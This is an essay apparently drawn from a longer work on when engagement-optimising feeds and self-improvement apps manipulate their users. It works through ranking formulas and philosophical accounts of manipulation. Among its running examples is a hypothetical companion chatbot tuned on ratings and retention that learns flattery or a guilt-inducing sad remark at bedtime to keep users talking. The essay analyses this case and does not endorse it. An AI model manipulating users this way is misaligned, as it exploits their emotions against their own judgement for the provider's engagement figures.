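# Legitimate and manipulative influence in engagement-optimising and self-improvement technology

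## Engagement optimisation, self-improvement tools and four running examples

Persuasive technology is technology designed to change what its users think, feel or do. Examples include a pill bottle that flashes when its owner should take a tablet and a video app that starts the next clip before the viewer has chosen one. Some persuasive products are self-improvement tools, which people adopt to change their own behaviour or state in pursuit of a goal, such as sleeping earlier or looking at a phone less often. Others hold people's attention because the provider (the company or body that designs and runs the product) earns money from it. Many products fit both descriptions. Because all these products share most of their techniques, it is hard to tell from the technique alone whether a person has reason to object to an influence. Philosophers, designers and legislators have proposed several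 tests for deciding this.

### Persuasive technology and the goals it serves

The psychologist BJ Fogg did most to establish the field. He founded the Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab in 1998, and many of his students went to work in the technology industry; one co-founded Instagram, according to Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology*. Fogg's 2003 book, *Persuasive Technology*, defines its subject as any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour. It also defines persuasion to exclude coercion and deception. By Fogg's definition, a banner advertisement that falsely reports a computer emergency is not persuasive technology, because it changes what people do by deceiving them. Under this exclusion, anyone who wants to know whether an app counts as persuasive technology must first settle whether it deceives or pressures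 its users, which is usually the point in dispute. The broader sense, without the exclusion, is more useful for comparing products.

Fogg (1998) argued in *Persuasive Computers* that persuasion requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. In his view, machines have no intentions, so a computer's persuasive intent must come from people. The designer may intend to change the user, as with a video game that teaches children healthy habits. The person who provides the device may intend the change, as when a mother gives her son an electronic organiser, hoping he will become more organised. Or users may intend to change themselves, as when someone buys a calorie counter to help change their diet. Several of these intentions can apply to one product, and in most of the hard cases the user's intention only partly matches the designer's. Fogg also suggested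 listing who gains and who loses. With a slot machine that has animation and narration, the manufacturer and the casino gain while the gambler loses time and money. He admitted that such tallies are highly subjective.

Reminders, streaks and rewards can all serve the user or the provider. Specker Sullivan and Reiner (2019), in *Digital Wellness and Persuasive Technologies*, observed that wellness apps often use the same strategies as the apps that compete for attention. The GlowCap, a medicine bottle cap discussed by Jacobs (2019) in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, flashes when its owner should take a dose. A push notification from a social app similarly lights up the phone, but Specker Sullivan and Reiner point out that its usual purpose is to increase the time the user spends on the app, regardless of how this affects the user. A streak,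 the running count of consecutive days on which someone has used an app, gives the user of a meditation app a reason to meditate every day and gives the provider a daily visit. Because the streak counts visits to the app, a person who meditates with the phone switched off all day breaks it.

Rewards can harm users even when users set the goals themselves. MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app, gives trophies or badges to people who reach health goals. Jacobs imagines a young woman with exercise bulimia who uses the app. The badges move her towards a target she set herself. Jacobs also cites research in which people with eating disorders believed the app contributed to their symptoms.

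### How engagement optimisation works

Engagement is the measured use of a product, such as time spent, clicks, return visits and renewals. Engagement optimisation means adjusting a product to raise engagement, usually through automated experiments or machine learning. The best-documented case is the ranking of social media feeds.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains why companies optimise for engagement. A company may care about revenue or about keeping its users happy, but neither goal helps software decide what to show one person at one moment. Engagement does, because every item in the feed produces a measurable response almost at once, so companies use it as a proxy for the larger goals. It is a close proxy for revenue when advertising pays for the service. *Better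 Feeds* (2025), by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, describes a cycle in which more time on the platform brings in more advertising revenue and more data for targeting advertisements. It names retention and time spent as the two key metrics of TikTok's system.

Before ranking begins, software removes items that break the platform's rules and narrows the rest, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate, such as liking it, replying to it, watching it to the end or reporting it. The model relies mainly on past behaviour, finding how similar people responded to similar items. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves interaction records on more than half a million videos.

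The next step turns the predictions into one number. Write P(a) for the predicted probability that the user takes action a, and w(a) for the weight that the provider attaches to that action. In the simplest design,

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … and so on for every action.

The item with the highest score goes to the top, apart from some reshuffling for variety.

Real weights are now public for one large platform. X, formerly Twitter, released its ranking code in August 2026 together with the weights, a release covered in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and X's own documentation describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. Social Media Today listed the values that a Business Insider reporter found in the code. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Signs of displeasure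 count against a post: −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. Outsiders cannot confirm that the live site runs on the same values, but they serve well enough for an illustration. Suppose three posts compete for one user's attention, with these invented probabilities:

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copied link (20) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
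| Friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.097 |
| Provocative political claim | 2% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.223 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 6% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.187 |

For the political post the sum is 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.004 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.223. The user sees it first, although it is the post they are least likely to like and most likely to report. Ranking by likes alone would put the photo first and the political post last. If the provider cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 3, the repair guide would rank first, with a score of 0.179 against the political post's 0.123.

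Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, described a change of this sort in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. He called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to draw responses, and said the company had therefore given the predictor a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts. In the table, that boost would lift the holiday photo from 0.097 to 0.797, and from last place to first.

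Engineers choose between such versions by randomly assigning users to the current version or the new one and comparing the figures. *xMTF* (2025) reports that, in one such test on a short-video platform with over 100 million users, its new method of combining predictions raised daily watch time by 0.833%. On this platform, a gain of 0.1% is statistically significant. A winning version replaces the old one. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, fully deployed the system described in *UniRec* (2026) after a test in which watch time rose by 0.675% and time in the app by 0.616%. In *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026), engineers gave extra weight to likes that come late in a video, on the theory that they show deeper interest, and watch time rose by 0.13%. Engineers can do all this without knowing why a version works, which is one reason to ask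 whether a system can learn to manipulate people when nobody intends it to.

A rise in engagement is weak evidence that users are better off, and different measures of engagement do not always move together. In the test reported in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), the number of videos per session rose from 28.52 to 31.16 while total viewing time and likes hardly changed. Some platforms also ask users directly about their satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that using questionnaire answers in the ranking improved satisfaction and increased both watch time and time in the app. The paper interprets the longer use as a sign of sustained value to users. That may be correct, but people who struggle to stop watching would also spend longer in the app.

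More direct evidence of a gap comes from X. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which researchers surveyed 715 users about their personal values and then examined their feeds. The ranking was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. People often reply because they disagree, and a formula like the one above gives a post as many points for an angry reply as for a friendly one.

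### Features that make stopping harder

Ranking determines what the user sees next. Other features affect whether the user stops at all, and these are usually called addictive design, a term that legislators have begun to define. AK EUROPA (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, presented a study led by Laura Wiesböck that assessed platforms on 55 questions about their addictive potential. It found at least 40 addiction-promoting elements each on Instagram and TikTok. The count does not measure how strongly any one element works, and the best-known elements affect stopping in quite different ways.

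Endless scrolling removes the end of the page. When readers reach the end of a newspaper or a page of search results, they have to decide whether to go on. A feed that loads new items as users scroll has no such end, so they have to set their own stopping point.

Autoplay changes which choice takes effort. Without it, a viewer must tap to watch another clip. With it, the next clip arrives unless the viewer taps to prevent it. (This has its innocent uses, for instance for a cook with wet hands.)

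Notifications reach people who have already stopped using an app. The phone buzzes, the user picks it up to see why, and a glance can turn into a new session.

When good items turn up at irregular intervals, any moment can seem like a bad time to stop, because the next item might be a good one, like the next pull on a slot machine. A feed can work this way without anyone planning it, simply because its predictions of what users will like are imperfect. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5%. Engagement is a rough guide to enjoyment, but rates this low suggest that users scroll past many posts they don't enjoy between the occasional ones they do.

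### Rational persuasion, coercion and nudging

Ethicists had terms for different kinds of influence before these products existed. Rational persuasion is influence by reasons and arguments, as when a doctor explains what smoking does to the lungs. Coercion is influence by a threat that the person cannot reasonably resist.

A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any or changing their cost much. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A hotel nudges guests when it puts up a notice saying most guests reuse their towels, whereas charging for extra towels is an ordinary incentive. Specker Sullivan and Reiner give the example of cash machines that return the card before the money so that customers don't leave the card behind. Few people object to this, and the designers had to pick some order. Specker Sullivan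 and Reiner also describe a Gmail feature that moves emails from three days earlier back to the top of the inbox and asks whether the user wants to reply. Google switched it on by default, and people who dislike it have to find the setting.

Jacobs notes that bioethics usually counts everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation. That would include the hotel notice as well as outright trickery, and most of what feeds and self-improvement apps do. A streak, for example, would count because it neither offers an argument for meditating nor forces anyone to meditate.

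### Four running examples

Four products, invented but close to real ones, allow a test of each proposed criterion on the same cases.

The focus app blocks feeds at hours its user sets, for a goal the user has chosen. A student might use it to block video and social apps from nine to noon on weekdays. Apple's "downtime" setting, introduced in 2018, works similarly.

The meditation app sells a monthly subscription, sends users a daily reminder and displays a streak. Its users want to be calmer, and the provider needs them to renew. These aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when a user has learned to meditate without help, or no longer gets anything from the sessions and opens the app each night to protect a 200-day streak.

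The short-video feed is free to users because advertisers pay for it. It ranks clips by predicted watch time and other actions, and has endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. People open it for amusement, for a recipe, or to put off work, and few have a definite goal they want it to help them reach.

The companion chatbot holds personal conversations, and its provider tunes it on users' ratings of its replies and on retention. A feed selects from existing clips, whereas the chatbot writes each reply, and the tuning makes it more likely to produce the kinds of reply that earned high ratings and return visits. A lonely user may find real comfort in these conversations. The same tuning might also favour flattery, or a sad remark when the user says good night, even though nobody at the company wrote either.

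All four products change what people do, and their notifications can look much the same on a locked screen. What criteria distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence?

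## What makes an influence manipulative: trickery, pressure and exploited weakness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. It does so because if everything between rational persuasion and coercion counted as manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, people could permissibly influence one another only by argument, which hardly anyone accepts. The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in March 2026, developed one of the competing theories himself and includes the objections to it.

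Most of the entry's examples come from everyday life, such as nagging, exaggerating, making someone feel guilty, threatening to withdraw a friendship, or making someone doubt their own judgement (gaslighting). A definition of manipulation should cover these, but probably not dressing smartly for a job interview.

### Bypassing or undermining reason

Many philosophers start from the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Taken literally, bypassing reason means causing behaviour without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising is popularly thought to do. But people still deliberate when they are guilt-tripped or nagged, and the users in the four running examples all think about what they are doing, though sometimes only briefly. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation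 as influence that people fail to notice, but people usually notice nagging. Others count any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulative. That would include a photograph of a smoker's lungs on a cigarette packet, which works largely by disgust but which few people would call manipulative.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) attacked the whole approach with a series of cases. In one, a doctor does not want to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment she insists on. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. The doctor used a bias she already had and did not cloud her thinking, so an account of manipulation has to include exploiting existing faults as well as creating new ones.

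In another of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and spends the time earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells it. Everything you believed on his word was true and you had good reason to trust him, but if you read about the plan in his diary, you would say he had been manipulating you. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons, because a manipulator cares only whether a reason works.

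This does not necessarily apply to every provider with something to sell. The maker of a meditation app might publish accurate articles on the benefits of regular practice purely because people who read them renew their subscriptions. That looks like ordinary commerce, whereas the friend's good advice is sinister because it was meant to prepare for a lie.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 version fits more of the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator uses the victim's reasoning rather than bypassing it. Someone who meditates on the two-hundredth night only to keep a streak going is arguably doing the right thing for the wrong reason, and if the provider designed the streak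 to have that effect, Renzo's definition applies. It is hard to say, though, which reasons count. A viewer who sincerely prefers clips to sleep is responding perfectly well to the reasons he or she recognises. If the definition instead refers to the reasons the viewer really has, whatever he or she thinks, someone else has to decide how important sleep is.

### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes beliefs, desires and emotions as three "levers" that other people can operate. Each lever has an ideal setting, and acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever away from it. Many later writers have adopted or adapted this definition. The last column of this table applies it to the running examples.

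| Lever | Ideal | Ways of moving it off | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | True, and in mind only when relevant | Lies, insinuations, red herrings | The meditation app tells users, falsely, that one missed day undoes their progress |
| Desire | In line with the person's own view of what they have most reason to do | Temptation, conditioning | The feed offers an irresistible clip at bedtime |
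| Emotion | Suited to the situation, and drawing attention to what matters in it | Sulking, stirring up guilt or fear | The companion chatbot's sad remark makes a user feel guilty about going to bed |

Under this definition, no technique is manipulative in itself. Whether its use is manipulative depends on the direction in which it pushes someone. In Noggle's view, a psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already believes worth wanting is practising therapy, and someone who describes a famine vividly so that listeners give it its proper weight is using moral persuasion. This is the paper's most useful idea for self-improvement tools, because it explains how a streak can be harmless in one product and objectionable in another. It also implies that the focus app is not manipulative, since the app brings a student's behaviour into line with the student's own plan for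 the morning.

This account has to specify whose ideals count, and Noggle chose the influencer's. Just as a liar says what he himself disbelieves, a manipulator leads others away from what he himself thinks right for them. On this view, a sincere person cannot manipulate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, illustrates the problem with an invented character, Egon, who is convinced that the ideal condition for everyone else is whatever serves Egon. He constantly lies and plays on people's feelings, but on Noggle's account he never manipulates anybody, because he never moves anyone away from what he regards as their ideal.

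Egon is a caricature, but milder versions of him are easy to find in companies. An engineer may honestly believe that people who watch for longer are enjoying themselves more, which is a convenient belief for anyone whose bonus depends on watch time. The questionnaire study of video recommendation made a similar inference when it treated longer use as a sign of value. Under the 1996 definition, an engineer who acted on this belief sincerely would not be manipulating viewers. Noggle accepted the same conclusion about sincere advertisers, though he doubted that any existed.

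Other versions of the trickery account set different conditions. Claudia Mills says a manipulator presents reasons they know are bad as if they were good. Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty belief, desire or emotion is typically not in the victim's interest. On her account, whether an influence is manipulative depends partly on who benefits, so much of the gentle trickery used by self-improvement tools would not count as manipulation.

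Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises a further objection with the example of a school cafeteria manager who puts the salad where children will see it first. Klenk thinks this is arguably manipulation, even though the manager isn't trying to give anyone a faulty desire. He wants the children to eat salad and does not much care how that comes about. Klenk's own theory builds on this carelessness. The people who run a short-video feed could give a similar defence, since they want watch time and none of them has to want viewers to lose sleep.

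### Pressure, and playing on a weakness

Nagging and emotional blackmail seem to be manipulative even when they deceive nobody. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who doubts that he needs a drug. His doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses, and he takes it to stay on good terms with her. She has not convinced him that he needs the drug, but she has not coerced him either, because refusing would have been awkward and difficult but not overwhelmingly so. On this view, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, although most philosophers who describe manipulative pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation.

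Two of the running examples exert pressure of this sort. By day 200, a user of the meditation app will lose something by skipping a night, but only because the provider built a counter that resets to zero. A chatbot that acts sad at bedtime makes leaving awkward, much as the doctor makes refusing awkward. But the focus app may press harder than either. If it keeps a video app locked until noon, the student cannot get in just by putting up with some awkwardness. So pressure alone can't be what makes an influence manipulative, unless the focus app, which does the most to accommodate its user, is the worst of the four products.

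The feed hardly presses at all. A viewer who closes it loses nothing except the next clip.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition is broader. He began with three ways to manipulate: deception, pressure, and playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will make the victim unable to resist, so he reduced the list to deception or playing on a weakness. This definition covers the feed if its provider relies on people's difficulty in stopping. But "weakness" can stretch to include any liking that a seller can use, and the definition leaves unclear why deception and playing on a weakness belong together.

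Rudinow also described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds. The man influences the officer's mind but changes only the psychiatrist's situation. Noggle compared the first method to riding a horse and the second to herding cattle, and preferred not to call the second manipulation.

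Autoplay and endless scrolling seem at first to change the viewer's situation, but they can still be manipulative, because manipulation doesn't have to work on the mind directly. If it did, a designer could escape the charge by rearranging the screen. In *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by having a handkerchief turn up where it will make him jealous. The hospital rules would have bound the psychiatrist whatever her temperament, whereas autoplay extends a session only because of how people choose when the easy option is to continue. This makes autoplay closer to Iago's handkerchief than to the hospital rules.

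### The endless feed and the Mistake Account

A viewer might open a short-video feed at half past ten, having decided to be asleep by eleven. At eleven she still thinks she should stop, but she watches until half past twelve, and advertisers pay for the extra ninety minutes. The clips are not misleading, and nobody threatens her. She acts from weakness of will, meaning that she goes against her own judgement of what is best.

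Neither trickery about facts nor pressure describes temptation well. Noggle's early paper counted temptation as manipulation even when the person tempted knows exactly what is happening, as Christ does when Satan suggests turning the stones into bread. But it treated temptation as a disorder of desire and said little about pressure.

*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (Noggle, 2020) explains trickery and manipulative pressure as two ways of getting people to make mistakes. It argues that manipulative pressure succeeds only when the person under pressure acts from weakness of will. Someone who gives in to nagging, for example, does so while thinking it would be better to refuse. Acting against one's own best judgement is a mistake, as a false belief is, even if every belief involved is true. The publisher's description of Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* calls this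 the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is influence that operates by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes.

On this account, the viewer makes a mistake when she chooses another clip at eleven at night while believing she should go to sleep. If the ranking and autoplay cause that choice, the feed manipulates her without making any false statement. Her choice counts as a mistake by her own judgement, which protects the account from a serious complaint. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales practices as manipulative, the critic Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. On this account, a man who has thought about it and would rather spend his evening on clips than on a novel does not act from weakness of will, even if others think he chose badly.

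It also means that the same clip, followed by the same autoplay, may manipulate one viewer but not another. Both viewers add ninety minutes to the provider's figures. Providers use experiments to decide which version of a feed to keep, but these experiments measure viewing time, which doesn't show which viewer was manipulated.

It is harder to distinguish inducing a mistake from profiting from one. A bakery beside a gym will sell some buns to people who had sworn off them, but the baker has hardly manipulated anyone by displaying buns in the window. The feed, by contrast, picks each clip because this particular viewer is predicted to keep watching, and it has removed the places where she might have stopped. If that makes a weak-willed choice more likely, the design seems to help induce the mistake. The size of that effect has to be measured by experiment.

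The provider might answer that some clip has to come next, so there is no neutral feed to compare it with. Defenders of nudging have made the same point about cafeterias, where something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a train so crowded that passengers are bound to bump into one another. If a man on his way to a job interview deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes, he could have avoided that bump even though some bumping was inevitable.

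Noggle concedes in his own survey that the claim about pressure and weakness of will may fail to convince, and cites criticism by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Two cases that Klenk devised against the older trickery account illustrate the doubt. Mark tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the horrible lunch he has cooked. Taylor hates drinking but joins in with his housemates because he needs the cheap room. Carola and Taylor both seem to be manipulated. Yet Carola may well judge that eating the lunch is best, and Taylor may judge the same about drinking the beer. If so, neither acts from weakness of will. A defender of the Mistake Account would have to find some other mistake in their reasoning, or say that the threats amount to coercion.

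The same doubt applies to the meditation app. Someone who sits down at two minutes to midnight to save a streak may have considered it and decided that the streak is worth ten minutes. Their mistake, if they are making one, is caring so much about the number. The late-night viewer fits Noggle's account better because we are assuming that she acts against her own judgement. The account could therefore be right about her even if it is wrong about pressure in general.

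### Manipulation without a sharp boundary

Cohen (2025), in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, thinks it is a mistake to search for a definition of manipulation. Cohen treats it as a cluster concept, meaning that some features count towards calling an influence manipulative but none is present in every case by necessity. The features include an intention to operate the person like a mechanism, getting inside the person's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, effects the person does not want, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees, so there is no line at which manipulation starts.

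The focus app has almost none of the features, while a chatbot that times its expressions of sadness for the user's bedtime could have nearly all of them. The feed is somewhere between. It exploits the difficulty of stopping, few viewers know how the ranking works, and some of the viewing is unwanted. But everybody now expects a feed to be endless, and on Cohen's list that counts against calling it manipulative. Oddly, this implies that a practice becomes a little less manipulative each time a competitor copies it.

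Cohen also denies that manipulation is even typically bad, arguing that the worst cases have given the whole class its reputation. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people to cooperate and understand one another where argument would be useless or make things worse. A host who flatters a shy guest a little to put them at ease does nothing wrong. This defence may fit social occasions like that one, and perhaps a companion chatbot that draws a lonely user into conversation, but it gives less support to an influence whose main purpose is to lengthen a session. Noggle objects that people who call something manipulative normally mean to criticise it, and that a neutral definition still leaves open what makes the bad cases bad.

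The disagreement is recent and ongoing. In *Manipulation*, their editorial for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with comments from four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

Some philosophers and lawyers would rather not wait for an agreed definition of manipulation. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence led people to complain and whether influence with that feature is a problem. Sophie Gibert argues that one can answer the important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Cass Sunstein wants a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers such a definition, describing manipulation as influence that fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative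 choice.

This suits anyone who has to judge a product with many features. A reviewer of the meditation app can assess the reminder, the streak and the renewal screen one by one, without first settling whether the app as a whole is manipulative. But Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that if manipulative acts have no element in common, there can't be one moral reason against all of them. The reviewer therefore has to say what is wrong with each feature separately.

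### When manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers treat manipulation as wrong by definition, in the way that murder is, partly because the word would then explain very little. Someone who asks what is wrong with an app and hears that it is manipulative expects to learn something about how the app works. They wouldn't if "manipulative" just meant "wrongly influential".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the view that manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences, with the case of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. An interrogator who can find the bomb only by playing on the terrorist's feelings surely ought to do so.

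A milder view is that manipulation is always wrong to some extent (*pro tanto* wrong), although other considerations may outweigh the wrong. The interrogator is justified, but something still counts against what he does, and he should have asked a straightforward question if it would have got the same answer. An even milder view is that manipulation is only presumptively (*prima facie*) wrong, and circumstances can cancel the presumption entirely. A playwright who works on the audience's emotions and a footballer who tricks the goalkeeper into going the wrong way do nothing even slightly wrong. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation is not wrong at all and the rest is wrong unless something outweighs it. Parmer, in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, similarly separates exceptions, which outweigh a wrong, from exemptions, which remove the ground for it.

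Which view is right matters to designers. Suppose a streak works partly by making people overvalue an unbroken run, but also leaves them calmer. If the calm outweighs a wrong, designers ought to keep looking for a better method, and should drop the streak once a plain weekly summary works equally well. If the presumption that manipulation is wrong does not apply, they can stop looking. The comparison that feed providers may draw between themselves and playwrights fits the clips, since people do come to be amused. It is weaker for features that keep people watching after they have decided to leave, because a play ends.

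### Keeping someone to their own resolution

A case where most of the usual objections to manipulation don't apply can help show why manipulation is wrong, when it is. The encyclopedia entry describes Tonya, who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her to keep her from going back. Among the philosophers' examples, this is the closest to a self-improvement tool, which is also meant to help people keep to a decision they are later tempted to abandon.

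Harm can make manipulation worse, but it cannot be the only thing wrong with it. Irving does Tonya no harm and very likely does her a great deal of good, so if harm were the whole explanation, his tactic would not be wrong at all. Yet it seems he would have done better to help her honestly if he could.

Loss of autonomy, the other obvious explanation, also has difficulty with this case, because Tonya herself decided to leave and Irving is defending that decision. Those who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can reply that Irving does nothing wrong, or that interfering with Tonya's choice this evening is a small wrong, outweighed by protecting her control over the years that follow. The second reply would explain why an honest conversation is preferable. But it assumes that one may reduce a person's autonomy now to increase it later, and some philosophers hold that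 nobody may do this to someone else. Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy at all. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not want a life free of manipulation, since so much of courtship involves it.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two grounds for calling manipulation wrong, respect for people's agency and dignity and concern for their welfare. In Tonya's case, the welfare ground gives little reason to object to what Irving does. Renzo relies on respect. In his view, someone who manipulates you towards your own goal has made your happiness his end, but he is still imposing it, because he has not left you free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Gibert would look for some independent right that Irving infringes. There is an obvious candidate if Irving lies to Tonya, but it is harder to name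 one if he plays on her sense of guilt, and an opponent may suspect that the right was invented to fit the case.

Gorin is more willing to excuse manipulation. He imagines a severely depressed patient whose doctor frames the options so that she chooses what she would choose when well. Gorin thinks this manipulation is not even slightly wrong, because the patient is not responding adequately to reasons at the time and the doctor is steering her towards something that her own point of view supports. The focus app easily meets the second condition, but the first is easier for a provider to abuse. A student tempted to watch a video at ten in the morning is far less impaired than a severely depressed patient, and a company that treated every passing temptation as incapacity could excuse almost anything it did for its users' good.

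By the standard of Noggle's 1996 paper, whether Irving is manipulating Tonya depends on how he influences her. If he vividly reminds her of what her partner did to her, he moves her desires towards her own judgement, which is counsel. If he invents an affair, he gives her a false belief, even if his purpose is good. This distinction seems the most helpful one to apply to software. A meditation app that shows users the reason they wrote down on the first day influences them honestly, as Irving does when he reminds Tonya of what happened. An app that shows users a false claim that most people who miss a day never come back deceives them, and they could fairly resent it even if it kept them meditating for years.

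Tonya, however, never asked for Irving's help, while people who install a self-improvement tool have asked for some help, within limits. When a user of the meditation app no longer needs it to be calm and opens it only to save her streak, the app is getting her to keep up a count of visits, which she never resolved to do.

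## Whether a system can manipulate when nobody means it to

Suppose that the companion chatbot answers "good night" with a sad remark, which its tuning favoured but nobody at the company wrote, and its user stays for another twenty minutes. If a friend behaved this way on purpose, we would probably call it manipulative, but the provider has an argument that the word does not apply here:

1. Manipulation requires an intention to manipulate.
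2. The chatbot is software, and software has no intentions.
3. The people who built it intended only to raise engagement.
4. Therefore nobody has manipulated the user.

The user may still have lost sleep, and the provider may regret that side effect. But on this argument the harm was accidental, so the user was not manipulated.

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation require an intention. Noggle's manipulator tries to move someone away from an ideal, and Renzo's intentionally interferes with people's reasoning. There is good reason to require this, because otherwise orchids that attract male bees by looking like female bees could count as manipulators, even though orchids have no intentions.

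But "an intention to manipulate" is ambiguous. It may mean only an intention to change what someone does, by means that happen to be manipulative. The provider has that intention, because it tunes the chatbot to make people return. So the argument needs a stricter reading, on which the influencer must also have the manipulative means in mind. That reading excuses too many people, including a man who learned as a child that sulking gets him his way and who may still sulk without ever thinking about how it works. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite Marcia Baron for a weaker requirement, on which a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it.

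### Manipulation as careless influence

Klenk drops the requirement of manipulative intent altogether. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk says that one person acts manipulatively towards another if and only if

- the first person aims for the second to do, think or feel something, by some method; and
- the first person disregards whether the method reveals to the second any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

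"Careless" here means unconcerned with whether the method helps the other person see why they should go along. A careless manipulator may still choose the method with great skill. Klenk compares this with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker is indifferent to whether a statement is true rather than trying to say something false.

One of Klenk's examples is a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. He has good reasons to go to bed, and she knows them, but the promise does not help him see them. On this account she manipulates him, though she may be right to do so. Klenk uses "manipulate" neutrally and leaves the moral question for later.

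In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk applies the definition to software that picks items for a feed, and argues that the aim of maximising engagement crowds out the aim of revealing reasons. A provider might object that giving people reasons is often a good way to keep them. For instance, the nutrition app Cronometer tells new customers by email that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. Klenk replies that if the company would have sent any message that worked equally well, it was choosing whatever was most likely to produce the behaviour, and this message just happened to be informative.

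Klenk answers the objection that software has no intentions by saying that its behaviour at least exhibits "intention-like states, such as aims", and that these are enough for manipulation. He also suggests treating the software as a method that its creators use, and inferring their aims from what they say and how they make money. This second answer seems safer, because a company that sells advertising plainly has aims, whereas philosophers may argue for a long time about whether a ranking formula does.

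A bolder argument in the same paper is less convincing. Klenk suggests that such software detects only correlations and cannot grasp reasons, so it cannot aim to reveal them, and its influence on people would therefore be necessarily manipulative. He was writing about feeds, but a present-day chatbot can explain why its user should go to bed as clearly as a friend could. If that explanation still counts as manipulation, the word no longer distinguishes the sad remark from the good advice. More recently, in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) has treated it as an open question how to judge influence that no identifiable human intention explains.

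The definition is also very broad. When the focus app locks a student out of a video site at nine o'clock, the lock does not show the student any reason to work, and its designers never expected it to. The best defence of the app is that the student set the hours, so the lock the designers supplied serves the student's own aim. That defence does not cover most advertising, or the smell of fresh biscuits at a house viewing, and Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulative in his sense. Someone who learns that a feed is manipulative in this sense therefore still does not know whether to object to it.

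The account still gives a practical test for self-improvement tools. Klenk asks whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications if these had not shown users any reason to be mindful. If the designers would have chosen them anyway because they raise engagement, the notifications are manipulative. Two apps could therefore send the same notification at the same hour and only one of them be manipulative, and users could not tell which from the notification alone.

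### The choice of metric, and carrying on

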